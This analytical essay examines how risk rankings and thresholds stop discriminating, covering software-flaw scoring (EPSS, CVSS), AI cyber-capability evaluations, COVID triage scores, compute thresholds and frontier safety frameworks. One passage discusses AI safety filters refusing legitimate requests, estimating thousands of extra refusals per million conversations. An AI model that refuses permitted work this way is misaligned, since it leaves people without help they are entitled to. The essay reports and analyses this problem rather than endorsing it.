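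Security teams must also deal with attackers who adapt. When harmless activity triggers an alarm, analysts often write an exclusion, a rule that makes the tool ignore that activity in future. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) finds that exclusions accumulate and persist in collections of detection rules. An exclusion that was correct when an analyst wrote it can later hide an attacker who uses the same program or machine. An expiry date, like the 15-day limit that the terror-alert task force proposed, would force someone to check whether the reason for the exclusion still holds.

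### AI safeguards that interrupt legitimate work

Filters that block dangerous requests to an AI model also have to detect something very rare. In early 2025, Anthropic reported that a version of its filters against weapons-related requests raised the refusal rate on ordinary customer traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or 3,800 extra refusals per million conversations. If ten of those million conversations were real attempts to get help with a weapon and the filter stopped all ten, only about one in 380 blocked conversations would have been dangerous. Ten is a guess, but there would have to be thousands of real attempts before most refusals were justified.

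Such a ratio can still be acceptable, because wrongly refusing a question usually does a customer little harm, while a weapon could kill thousands. Astra refused 91.5% of requests for help with cyberattacks, but that is only its hit rate. Without the false-alarm rate, nobody can work out how much legitimate work the model refuses.

An average would also hide how unevenly false alarms fall on users. Someone who asks for recipes will almost never trigger a cybersecurity filter, while someone who tests networks for a living may trigger it every day, because attackers and defenders ask similar questions. Releasing GPT-6 Cyber only to approved defenders is like adjusting one patient's alarm limits. It reduces false alarms for the people who get the most of them, provided OpenAI can tell defenders from attackers when it approves them.

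*Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, describes hospitals where staff, exhausted by earlier alarms, deliberately disabled or avoided later ones. Customers can't switch off a filter this way. If it blocks a legitimate question, they can only rephrase it, apply for special access or use another company's model. Rephrasing makes honest customers harder to distinguish from people trying to get around the filter.

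Staff at an AI company can ignore the alarms they receive. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious monitoring alarms guards against the habit that Bliss and colleagues observed, because an alarm that nobody investigates leads to a pause. But if nearly all alarms are false, staff will come to expect each new one to be false, and the time limit gives them a reason to dismiss it quickly.

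## Whether relative rankings stay informative

If every item becomes more dangerous by the same amount, the ranking stays the same and staff can still sort by score. But AI progress is rarely that even. A new model may be far better than the last at attacking browsers and only slightly better at attacking industrial equipment. The danger then rises much more for some flaws than for others, and the old ranking goes out of date.

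### How unequal gains change the order

Suppose again that 1,000 items have scores with a standard deviation of 1, but that each item now gains a different amount. The gains follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of g and do not depend on the old scores. The average gain has no effect on the order, because it moves every item equally. The old and new scores have a covariance of 1, and the new scores have a variance of 1 + g<sup>2</sup>, so the correlation between old and new is:

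ρ = 1 / √(1 + g<sup>2</sup>)

Kendall's tau measures how far two rankings agree. It is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders. For normally distributed scores:

τ = (2/π) arcsin ρ

The share of pairs that switch order is (1 − τ)/2. The last column below shows how many of the new worst 100 items staff could expect to reach if they kept working from the old list.

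| Spread of gains (g) | Correlation | Kendall's tau | Pairs that swap | New worst 100 reached with the old list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0% | 100 |
| 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 8% | 83 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 15% | 68 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 25% | 47 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 35% | 29 |

The share of swapped pairs understates how much triage suffers. When g is 0.5, 85% of pairs keep their order, yet the old list misses 32 of the new worst 100. This is because many items sit near the edge of the top tenth, and a modest gain can move them across it. An old list is still better than a saturated flag. When g is 1, the list includes 47 of the worst 100, whereas the flag in the earlier example found only 20 after the first rise.

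Most swaps happen between items that started close together. With g at 0.5, two items that started 0.3 apart have about a 34% chance of changing places, and two that started 2 apart have a 0.2% chance. An outdated ranking can therefore still separate the highest items from the lowest even when it is no longer useful for choosing between neighbours.

Gains also accumulate, so a list that nobody updates becomes steadily less accurate. Four independent rounds of gains with a spread of 0.5 have the same effect as one round with a spread of 1. Accuracy falls faster if the weakest items gain most. If this halves every gap between items, random gains with a spread of 0.5 reverse the order of 25% of pairs instead of 15%.

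Remeasuring every item restores the right order if the new scores are accurate. In practice, how informative the rankings stay depends on how quickly and accurately someone can remeasure the items.

### How EPSS ranks software flaws

FIRST publishes new EPSS scores every day, which makes EPSS a good test of whether frequent measurement can keep a ranking useful. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) describes how the team built version 3. They started with reports from sensors around the world, including intrusion detectors and decoy machines. A flaw counted as exploited on a given day if any sensor recorded an attempt to use it, even if the attempt failed. Over six and a half years, the sensors recorded attempts on 12,243 flaws, 6.4% of those published.

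For each flaw, the developers then collected 1,477 facts that might predict an attack. These include the software's maker, the type of weakness, the flaw's age, words in its description, the components of its CVSS score, whether exploit code is public, and whether the flaw is in KEV. A series of decision trees turns these facts into a probability, each correcting some of the errors left by the trees before it. The developers trained the final version on data from the year to October 2022 and used it to predict attacks in December 2022.

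Sorting all the flaws by predicted probability and cutting the list at every possible point gives a coverage and an efficiency for each cut. Plotting one against the other gives a curve, and the area under it is 1 for a perfect ranking. For a random ranking, the area is about equal to the share of flaws that attackers exploit. EPSS version 3 scored 0.779 on this measure, and CVSS scored 0.051 on the same data. Reaching 82% coverage required flagging 7.3% of all flaws with EPSS and 58% with the CVSS threshold of 7.0.

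Version 5 came out on 15 June 2026. According to Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*, it scored 0.633 on data from 4 May, compared with 0.514 for version 4 and about 0.025 for a random guess. The 0.779 for version 3 was measured on different flaws and attacks, so it doesn't show that EPSS has got worse. Empirical Security trains the model, so these are the developer's own figures. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) notes that FIRST does not share the underlying data, the model or its source code, so outsiders can test only the published scores.

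The area under the curve also mixes easy predictions with hard ones. EPSS covers more than 318,000 flaws of every age. Attacks are much easier to predict for a flaw that attackers have used for years than for one published last week, and security teams mostly need help with new flaws.

### An independent test on new flaws

In *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) tested EPSS version 4 on new flaws only. They reconstructed each flaw's CVSS and EPSS scores from 30 days after its publication and removed any flaw already in KEV. Then they took the top 5% by each score and counted how many of those flaws CISA added to KEV over the next 180 days.

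| | Published March–December 2025 | Published January–March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws to choose from | 38,368 | 15,141 |
| Flaws selected by each score | 1,919 | 758 |
| Flaws later added to KEV | 40 | 11 |
| Reached with EPSS | 16 | 3 |
| Reached with CVSS | 5 | 4 |
| Possible range for CVSS with other tie-breaks | 3 to 9 | 1 to 5 |
| Missed by both | 21 | 6 |

A random 5% would have included about two of the 40 flaws in the 2025 group, so EPSS did eight times as well as chance, and CVSS about two and a half times as well. EPSS had no lead in early 2026, but 11 flaws are too few to show whether it had become less accurate or the result was due to chance.

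CVSS did badly partly because it gives too many flaws the same score near the top of its scale. In 2025, 3,743 flaws tied at 9.8, so a tie-breaking rule based on publication date filled 1,678 of the 1,919 places. EPSS has much finer scores, and no more than 19 flaws ever tied at Martinuz and Ceravolo's cutoff.

The CVSS list was also less stable than the EPSS list, although a severity score isn't supposed to depend on what attackers do. Between day 7 and day 30, 25% of the places on the 2025 CVSS list went to different flaws, compared with 14% on the EPSS list. One cause is that different organisations score the same flaw differently. CVE-2025-68613, for example, had a CVSS score of 9.9 from one organisation at day 7 and 8.8 from the NVD at day 30, which took it off the list. Its EPSS score rose from 0.035 to 0.638 in the same period, and CISA added it to KEV about seven weeks later.

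KEV is an incomplete record of attacks, so some of the flaws counted as mistakes may have been good choices to fix. But both scores missed more than half of the flaws that entered KEV. EPSS is clearly the better way to order a long list of new flaws, but a team that fixed only the top 5% would still have left most of the known dangers in place.

### Whether EPSS moves too late

Security vendors often object that EPSS follows attacks instead of predicting them. *EPSS Score Is Predictive, but Late* (Netzer, 2026) examined 22 of the 122 flaws that CISA added to KEV between October 2025 and March 2026. The median change in EPSS score was 121 times larger after the listing than before it. All 22 scores jumped on the second day after the listing, and eight of the flaws were under attack before they were listed.

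Netzer's employer, Nucleus, sells a product that combines EPSS with other signals, and the article doesn't explain how it chose the 22 flaws. The jump is unsurprising because KEV membership was an input to version 3 and probably still is. A large jump after a flaw is listed also doesn't show that its earlier score was too low. A flaw can rank near the top from its first week without its score changing, and 16 of the 40 flaws in the 2025 test were in the top 5% before CISA listed them.

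However, the independent test supports a weaker version of the objection. Of the 2025 flaws, 22 entered KEV between 8 and 30 days after publication. At day 7, EPSS and CVSS had each selected 10 of them. EPSS therefore had no advantage for the flaws that needed the fastest response, perhaps because a week is too short for exploit code and online discussion to build up. A team can make up for some of this by checking KEV and other reports of attacks every day and using EPSS for flaws that aren't in them. Empirical Security's *Empirical Foundation* concedes that nobody needs a prediction for a flaw that attackers are visibly using. It adds that a lack of observed attacks means only that the company's sensors didn't detect any.

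EPSS also depends on future attacks resembling past ones. FIRST updated the scores daily but used the same version of the model from March 2025 until June 2026, while AI models became far better at finding and exploiting flaws. If AI makes it easy to exploit a type of flaw that attackers once found unattractive, a model trained on older attacks will rank those flaws too low until someone retrains it.

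There is some evidence that AI finds different types of flaws from those attackers usually exploit. *Don't Judge an AI-Discovered CVE by Its Category* (Verma, 2026) compared about 185 flaws credited to AI with 1,654 flaws from 2026 that had public exploits. Memory corruption, where an attacker makes a program overwrite its own memory, accounted for 50.1% or 57.7% of the weaknesses in the AI group (the article gives both figures) and about 10% in the other. Injection, where an attacker gets a program to run text as commands, accounted for about 4% of the AI group and 24% to 31% of the other.

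Ranking the AI-found flaws low because of their type appears to be a mistake. Public exploits existed for 29 of the 185 (16%), compared with 4% of all 2026 flaws. Attackers had used four of them (2.2%), compared with 0.5% of all flaws. Because four cases are very few, the 95% interval is wide, from about 0.6% to 5.4%. Garrity's larger sample of AI-assisted finds showed little difference from other flaws. Researchers also tend to point AI at important software such as Windows, which attackers would target no matter who found the flaws.

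Verma works for Securin, another vendor, and does not report how EPSS ranked the 185 flaws. The figures are a reason to test EPSS separately on AI-found flaws but don't show that it fails on them. The scores are public, so the test would be simple to run, but it would need several hundred AI-found flaws to include enough attacks.

### Two AI models with nearly the same results

AI models are harder to rank than software flaws because there are few top models and their scores are often close. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were two leading models of spring 2026. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 did slightly better than Mythos Preview on AISI's expert-level security tasks, but describes the two as about equal overall.

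Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had even closer results on AISI's longest tasks, which take an expert at least eight hours. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview solved all six of these tasks on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, and it solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit. The upper error bounds on both models' 80% time horizons were therefore very high.

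AISI kept the token limit partly to preserve differences between models. Without it, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate the horizons. The limit is a simple way to make an easy test harder, but it changes what the ranking measures. A model that does well on a small token budget may not be the best on a large one, and AISI found that recent models benefit most from extra tokens. An attacker with money to spend would care more about the ranking at a large token budget.

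On AISI's simulated networks, GPT-5.5's rank relative to Mythos Preview depended on which version of Mythos Preview AISI tested. GPT-5.5 and the first version of Mythos Preview each solved The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, while the newer version solved it in 6. The newer version's lead over both could be luck. Cooling Tower separates the models better, because only the newer Mythos Preview had solved it.

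A tester could fairly conclude that the newer version of Mythos Preview was probably the best attacker, and that GPT-5.5 and the first version were too close to rank. Rankings should allow ties like this. Forcing every model into first, second or third place would make small, possibly random differences look real, and a model's rank could change with the next ten runs.

### Pooling many benchmarks into one scale

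When single tests no longer separate the best models, analysts can combine results from many tests. Epoch AI does this in its Capabilities Index, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains the method. Ho, Denain and colleagues collected 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and fitted the same curve that exam designers use, treating each benchmark like an exam question. A program finds the capability of each model, and the difficulty and steepness of each benchmark, that best match all the results.

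Only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs had a result, but the method can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. If an old model and a new one share no benchmarks, a third model tested on some of each one's benchmarks can link them. Old, easy benchmarks separate weak models and new ones separate strong models, so the models in between provide the links.

The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of an old benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its steepness to 1. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI capabilities, explains that the public index uses a different scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Models rank in the same order on both scales, but neither scale measures how dangerous a model is.

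In the 2025 data, GPT-5 had a capability of 2.65 and OpenAI's older o3 had 2.51. The fitted curve gives them 93.4% and 92.5% on WinoGrande, a difference too small to rely on. On an equally steep benchmark with a difficulty of 2.5, the scores would be about 54% and 50%. Pooling works because it includes tests where models still fail. If the best models got full marks on every benchmark in the collection, the results would set no upper limit on their capability. Because the program penalizes extreme values, it would still produce an estimate, but that estimate would depend more on the penalty than on the models' results.

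The main assumption is that one number can describe a model. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is false but make the assumption because it is simple. Claude models did better than the index predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while some Gemini models did the reverse. The estimates are also less reliable for new benchmarks. Few models do well on them at first, so the method probably overestimates their difficulty.

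A ranking of general capability is only a rough guide to danger. *Frontier Lag* lists the index's subjects as coding, mathematics, agentic work (tasks with many steps), knowledge and writing. The Decoder reports that AISI sees skill at cyberattacks as increasingly a by-product of general progress, which suggests that the index would put most models in roughly the right order for hacking. It could easily misplace a model tuned for security work, such as GPT-6 Cyber. The same method would work on dangerous-capability evaluations, but it requires results from many models on overlapping tests, and developers often run private tests.

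The ten best models on the index were also within about 0.2 units of each other. The best available score was rising by 0.55 units a year, so about four months of progress separated first place from tenth. That gap is still meaningful, because Ho and colleagues found that capability closely tracks METR's time horizons, and by their formula 0.2 units corresponds to a horizon about twice as long. But the order within this group can change with each release, so anyone using it to decide which model to test first needs a recent ranking.

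### Ranking patients who have the same illness

Hospitals faced a similar crowding problem during the COVID-19 pandemic, when they had to plan for more patients than ventilators. Many planned to use the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which rates six organ systems from 0 to 4 and adds the ratings for a total from 0 to 24. Doctors designed it to describe how ill patients with sepsis were. Healio's *SOFA score ‘inadequate’ for triaging critically ill patients with COVID-19* (2021) mentions a survey of 26 American pandemic triage policies, 20 of which used SOFA.

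The same article reports that Raschke and colleagues tested SOFA on 675 patients with COVID-19 pneumonia at 18 intensive care units in the southwestern United States. All the patients went on to need a ventilator, and nearly 60% died or went into hospice care. The researchers measured accuracy as the chance that a patient who died had a higher score than one who survived. A coin toss would score 0.5. SOFA scored 0.59 (95% interval 0.55 to 0.63), and age alone scored 0.66 (0.62 to 0.70).

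One explanation is range restriction, where a measure predicts less well within a group whose members are alike. Every patient in the study had failing lungs, and 83.5% had a respiratory rating of 3 or 4. For each of the other five organ systems, between 72% and 97% had a rating of 0 or 1. ContagionLive's *SOFA Score Insufficient for Predicting COVID-19 Mortality Before Intubation* also reports that few patients had a total score of 0 to 2. Such patients usually survive, so including more of them makes a group easier to rank.

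The effect is easy to calculate if the relationship between score and outcome is a straight line with the same amount of random error throughout. Let r be the correlation in the whole population and u be the spread of scores in the narrower group as a fraction of the original spread. The correlation within the group is:

r′ = ru / √(1 − r<sup>2</sup> + r<sup>2</sup>u<sup>2</sup>)

If a score correlates with danger at 0.7 and the spread of scores halves, the correlation falls to 0.44. The correlation also falls when staff rank only the items above a threshold. If scores are normally distributed, the top tenth have 41% of the original spread, so the correlation among those items would be only about 0.37. An imperfect score is therefore least useful for choosing among the worst items, even though triage depends mainly on those choices.

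Range restriction can't be the whole explanation for SOFA. In *SOFA score performs worse than age for predicting mortality*, Sherak, Sajjadi and colleagues (2024) compared 2,648 COVID-19 inpatients in a Connecticut hospital system to 75,601 intensive care patients from before the pandemic.

| Patients | SOFA | Age |
|---|---|---|
| All admitted with COVID-19 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| COVID-19 patients in intensive care | 0.56 | 0.70 |
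| Intensive care patients before the pandemic | 0.74 | 0.63 |

SOFA was less accurate among all the COVID-19 patients than among the earlier patients, although the scores had the same standard deviation, 2.7, in both groups. Something about the disease itself must also have affected accuracy. ContagionLive reports that only three of the six organ ratings are associated with death from COVID-19, so the other three may have added mostly noise to the total. Age, however, is an unusually strong predictor for this disease.

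The table still shows the narrowing effect, since both measures were less accurate among COVID-19 patients in intensive care than among everyone admitted with the disease. *Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) Score and Mortality Prediction* also fits this pattern, reporting a high score of 0.88 for SOFA in 320 patients with severe breathing trouble at Henry Ford Hospital. Only 111 of them needed a breathing tube, so the group probably included a much wider range of severity than the one Raschke and colleagues studied.

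Rationing rules made the problem worse by grouping the scores. *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care* describes New York's rule, which gave top priority to every patient with a SOFA score of 7 or less and broke ties by lottery. The median score in the study by Raschke and colleagues was 6, so at least half of its patients would have been in the top tier, with a lottery deciding among them. Because the score was only slightly better than a coin toss, the hospital would have lost little by drawing lots, and a lottery at least treats everyone in the tier equally.

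SOFA thus failed in two ways that could also undermine rankings of AI models and software flaws. Patients' scores had become similar, and the scores included factors that no longer predicted the outcome. Retraining EPSS on recent attacks addresses the second problem, but patients, models or flaws that really are alike will remain hard to rank.

### What an order leaves out

Even a perfect ranking does not measure how dangerous each item is. Items with scores of 1, 2 and 3 have the same order as items with scores of 101, 102 and 103. If every score rises by the same amount, the ranking does not change, whether the rise is trivial or takes every item past a level that nobody should accept.

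The highest-ranked item on a list may not be very dangerous. Only about one in 120 of the flaws that EPSS ranked in the top 5% in 2025 entered KEV within the next 180 days. Even the lowest-ranked item may be too dangerous. If every model that a company plans to release could help someone build a biological weapon, the company gains nothing by knowing which would help least. Comparing a model with its rivals has the same limit, though it may show marginal risk, the extra danger that one more release adds.

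A rule based on rank also selects the same number of flaws however many are dangerous. A team that always fixes the top 100 will fix 100 whether five are dangerous or 900. A percentage has a similar problem, because the number it selects depends on the total number of flaws rather than on how many attackers are using. The top 5% came to about 200 flaws a month in the 2025 test, but 5% of the flaws published in November 2026 would be about 860.

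Treating a patient's position on the SOFA scale as a level of danger can be misleading. Sherak and colleagues note that many guidelines took a score of 6 or more to mean that a patient was unlikely to survive. In their COVID-19 group, only 33% of the patients at or above that score died. A hospital could have used the score to decide who went first, but turning away patients who scored 6 or more would have meant refusing people who had a two-in-three chance of living.

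Probabilities can show how large risks are as well as how they rank, if they are accurate. EPSS gives each flaw a probability of exploitation, so a team can also estimate the total risk to a machine. If a machine has 100 flaws that each have a 1% chance of exploitation, and the chances are independent, the probability that attackers exploit at least one is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%. A team that looked only at rank might ignore all 100 because each would rank low.

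Jacobs and colleagues found that version 3's probabilities closely matched the attacks that followed. They also report an average squared error of 0.016, where 0 is perfect. This is a good result, but the error was low partly because attackers used only about 4% of the flaws that month. Predicting 4% for every flaw would have given an error of about 0.04.

A capability shift can make exploitation probabilities wrong without changing their order. Suppose better AI tools double the chance of exploitation for every flaw. A team using the same EPSS list would still fix the flaws most likely to be exploited first. But until the model was recalibrated, its scores would imply a 63% chance that a machine with 100 flaws, each scored at 1%, would have at least one exploited, when the true figure was 87%.

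## Moving, adding or replacing thresholds

When a threshold no longer separates items, an organisation can let the threshold rise with the scores, add a tier above the highest one, judge each item by how much danger it adds, or estimate expected harm directly.

### Thresholds that move with the frontier

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many AI models will exceed fixed amounts of training compute, including the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. It also forecasts how many will meet a relative threshold, which covers any new model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. The table gives the median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets.

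| Year | Total above 10<sup>25</sup> by year's end | Total above 10<sup>26</sup> by year's end | New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

Raising the fixed threshold tenfold would delay the growth in the number of models above it by about two years. The forecast is for 47 models above 10<sup>26</sup> at the end of 2027, close to the 45 above 10<sup>25</sup> at the end of 2025, and the count then keeps growing at much the same pace.

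The relative threshold's column counts only one year's new models, while the other two columns are running totals, so the threshold looks more selective than it is. About 48 new models would pass 10<sup>25</sup> in 2028, and the relative threshold would cover about a third as many new models that year. If models kept their obligations after the relative threshold rose, about 60 would have them by the end of 2028.

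Actual counts are too old to test most of the forecast. Epoch AI lists 33 models at or above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the newest from about mid-2025, and another 22 that it believes fall below the threshold but cannot rule out. These counts are consistent with the forecast of 45 models by the end of 2025, but they cannot test the forecast of 77 by the end of 2026. Only nine of the 33 estimates are high-precision. Developers know how much compute they used, but outsiders often have to infer it from benchmark scores, with an average error of a factor of 2.2.

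The steady 14 to 16 models a year also depends on Kumar and Manning's assumption that the largest run's share of total training compute would vary but have no trend. They projected that total and divided it among models of different sizes in roughly the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. Under these assumptions, the number of models close to the largest hardly depends on how fast compute grows. The number was less steady in their historical data, at 7, 19, 16 and 11 from 2020 to 2023. Their model gives 31 for 2024, when the largest run was no bigger than the year before and other developers had time to catch up. A relative threshold can therefore saturate too if progress at the frontier pauses.

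The main drawback of a threshold that rises with the largest training run is that older models drop below it while remaining as dangerous as they were. The largest run on Epoch AI's list is xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so a factor-of-ten rule would put the threshold at 4.6 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Of the 25 models with a numerical estimate, only six are above that. The other 19 include GPT-4o and Llama 3.1-405B, which Meta published for anyone to download. Kumar and Manning cite growth in training compute of four to five times a year. At that rate, a model that starts as the largest falls below the threshold in about 18 months. A new model trained with the same compute would also fall below it, even though better training methods would probably make it more capable than the old one.

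One company's decision can also move the threshold for everyone. Without Grok-3, the largest run on the list would be Claude Opus 4's, and 18 models would fall within a factor of ten of it. Including Grok-3 raises the threshold enough to exclude 13 of them.

Kumar and Manning note that the choice between a fixed and a relative threshold depends on whether danger comes from the absolute amount of compute or from a model's position relative to the frontier. A relative threshold makes sense for dangers that fade as defenders adapt, such as the ability to find flaws that older tools missed. It works poorly for biological weapons, because a model that can help someone make a known virus is just as helpful after a better model exists.

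European law already combines a relative standard with a fixed threshold. The AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, but it uses a fixed compute threshold to identify models that have them. In July 2025 that threshold covered all frontier models, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). The EU's safety rules for such models were drafted on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow them, according to a statement in Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. The EU's AI Office can adjust the threshold, but if it stays where it is, it may soon cover many companies whose models are far behind the frontier.

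*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI called on 1 December for limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, with the limits rising as confidence in safety grows. Because these limits are relative to people rather than rival models, they wouldn't move just because a competitor trained a larger model. But somebody would have to decide when confidence has grown enough to raise them, and the proposal doesn't specify the exact threshold.

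### Adding a tier above the highest one

A new top tier can separate the most dangerous items without exempting the rest. AI companies can voluntarily sign the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act, and those that sign must define such a tier. For each major risk, a signatory must set measurable tiers based on what models can do, including at least one that its model has not reached. It must also describe the safeguards for each tier and estimate when it will have a model beyond the highest tier reached so far.

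A company that follows this rule has to write another tier when its best model reaches the top of the scale, and the required forecast should give it time to do so.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, has three tiers for cyberattacks. Tier 3 has the same definition as Critical in the company's Preparedness Framework, so when OpenAI declared Astra Critical on 1 September, the model was also in the top tier of the company's European scale. The *Change record* (2026) from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, shows only formatting changes to the framework's web page by 10 September. The public document is a summary, so OpenAI may have given the AI Office a version with a fourth tier.

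OpenAI's public document also has no tiers for harmful manipulation, such as using AI to interfere in elections. The company calls its approach exploratory and argues that monitoring after release works better than testing beforehand. That may be true, but the Code requires tiers for four listed risks, including manipulation.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) tabulated the cyber capability thresholds of seven developers. OpenAI and Microsoft had two levels each. The other five, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Amazon, had only one, so a model that crossed it had no higher level to reach.

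A fourth cyber tier would need a definition that some current models fail to meet. One candidate is breaking into networks while skilled defenders watch and respond. AISI's Zero Energy had no such defenders, so even a perfect record there wouldn't show whether a model can do this. The tier would help testers only if they could build that test and if a model that passed it needed different safeguards.

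A new tier can also weaken an old one. If a company moves its strictest duty, such as halting development, from the old top tier to the new one, it has in effect raised the threshold for that duty. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reviewed twelve companies' policies and found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification. The Code requires companies to record the reasons for each change and gives them five business days to send the AI Office each update. It does not make the reasons public, and companies still write their own tiers. A company could satisfy the rule with little effort by defining a top tier so extreme that no model would reach it for years, which would leave all its dangerous models together in the tier below.

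### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the danger that a model adds to what people can already do without it. The argument for judging releases by marginal risk is that a decision should depend on what it changes. If anyone can already download a model that writes working attacks, withholding a weaker one protects nobody and prevents honest people from using it.

The Code applies this reasoning to theft. A company doesn't have to meet the Code's security requirements for a model whose capabilities are inferior to those of a model anyone can download. This makes sense if the downloadable model is better at everything dangerous. But the exemption doesn't specify which capabilities to compare, and a model that is weaker overall can still be better at, say, designing proteins.

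The result of any such comparison depends on the baseline. Suppose 1% of novices could complete a harmful task with the tools of 2021, 4% with last year's AI models, 5% with a rival's current model and 5.5% with the developer's new model. The new model multiplies the success rate by 5.5, about 1.4 or 1.1, depending on which baseline the developer chooses. Jackson and colleagues object that many company policies compare new models with earlier AI systems instead of with people working without AI, and so treat growing danger as normal progress.

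Small increases also compound. Suppose a regulator allows any release that raises the yearly probability of a catastrophe by at most a tenth relative to what is already available. Seven releases at that limit would nearly double the probability, and 25 would raise it more than tenfold. A rule that capped the probability at twice its level before the first release would block the eighth.

Competitors can cause this drift without intending it. One company releases a model slightly more dangerous than its rival's, and the rival then uses that model as the baseline for its next release. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry.

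A defender of marginal risk can correctly reply that the last company's release in such a chain did little harm by itself, and that stopping it would leave nearly all the danger in place. But each release also becomes part of the next company's baseline, so its full effect includes whatever it makes easier for others to justify. A complete estimate of marginal risk would count this, though nobody has a good way to measure it.

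The Code limits the drift when companies compare models. A company can give outside evaluators less access to a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have been on the market before the Code was published or have passed a full risk assessment, and there must be no other good reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The new model must not pose materially different risks or score higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the danger.

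On a saturated benchmark, a much more capable successor would look no more dangerous than the reference model. The Code calls for state-of-the-art benchmarks, which should help, but it also allows lightweight ones. A company should therefore have to show that the reference model still fails a good share of the tasks.

A fixed baseline like OpenAI's prevents the drift but eventually saturates. Developers could avoid choosing between baselines by publishing two figures for each release, the increase in risk over the best available alternative and the increase since a fixed date. The first would show what stopping the release would achieve, and the second would show how much danger had built up since that date.

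### Estimating expected harm

Expected harm is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. Suppose a company has two models rated Critical. It sells the first to the public and estimates a 1% chance per year that someone will use it in an attack causing $2 billion of damage. Only approved defenders can use the second, which has a 0.2% chance of contributing to an attack causing $500 million of damage.

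First model: 0.01 × $2 billion = $20 million a year

Second model: 0.002 × $500 million = $1 million a year

Both models get the same grade, but their expected harm differs by a factor of 20, so the first model should get more of the testers' time if testing would reduce both risks by the same proportion. The expected-harm scale has no maximum, so a third model with an expected harm of $400 million would still be distinguishable from the other two.

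These estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. If that range is the 95% interval for each estimate, and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is only about a 4% chance that the second model is more dangerous than the first. But if the company's limit is $10 million a year, there is a 28% chance that the first model is below it. Rough estimates can be good enough to rank very different items even when they can't show which side of a limit an item is on.

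Expected harm is also the same for a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 trillion as for a certain loss of $1 billion. Many people would want much stronger protection against the possible trillion-dollar loss. A regulator can provide it by setting a separate limit on the probability of the worst outcomes, as aviation authorities do.

The Code requires companies to estimate both probability and severity, but lets them express the result as a word such as "moderate" or as a risk matrix. A company can therefore comply while using the kind of coarse score that saturates. OpenAI's European framework counts a risk as severe if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident, but gives no maximum acceptable probability for such an incident. This is typical of the industry, since all twelve companies in the review by Stelling and colleagues scored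 below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate.

### Bayesian networks

In January 2026, Jackson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed calculating cyber risk with Bayesian networks. These are diagrams in which each node is an uncertain fact, such as how well a model writes malicious code, and each arrow shows that one fact affects the probability of another. Analysts assign probabilities to the starting nodes and specify how every other node depends on those that point to it. When new evidence arrives, a program updates the probabilities throughout the network.

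A network with two nodes shows the arithmetic. Suppose analysts think there is a 60% chance that a model can write expert-level phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords. A campaign succeeds 10% of the time if the model has this skill and 2% if it doesn't. The overall probability of success is:

0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 2% = 6.8%

The model then passes a test that 90% of skilled models pass and 20% of unskilled ones pass. The probability that it has the skill rises to 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.08), or 87%, and the probability that a campaign succeeds rises to 9.0%. If the test were so easy that every model passed, the result would leave the estimate at 6.8%. A Bayesian network therefore gives a saturated test no weight, provided the analysts know that it has saturated. They still need harder tests to get the missing information.

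Analysts can also use the network to infer causes from outcomes. If a campaign using the model succeeds, the probability that the model has the skill rises from 60% to 88%. Analysts can change one input at a time to find out which matters most, and so which test or defence to fund first.

Jackson and colleagues chose phishing as their case study but did not propose a specific threshold. They expect early networks to be small or medium-sized and to cover only a few critical risks. They argue that the method is useful because it can combine test results, incident reports and expert opinion where no single source is sufficient. Researchers have used it to study other subjects with little data, including ship collisions and chains of accidents at industrial plants.

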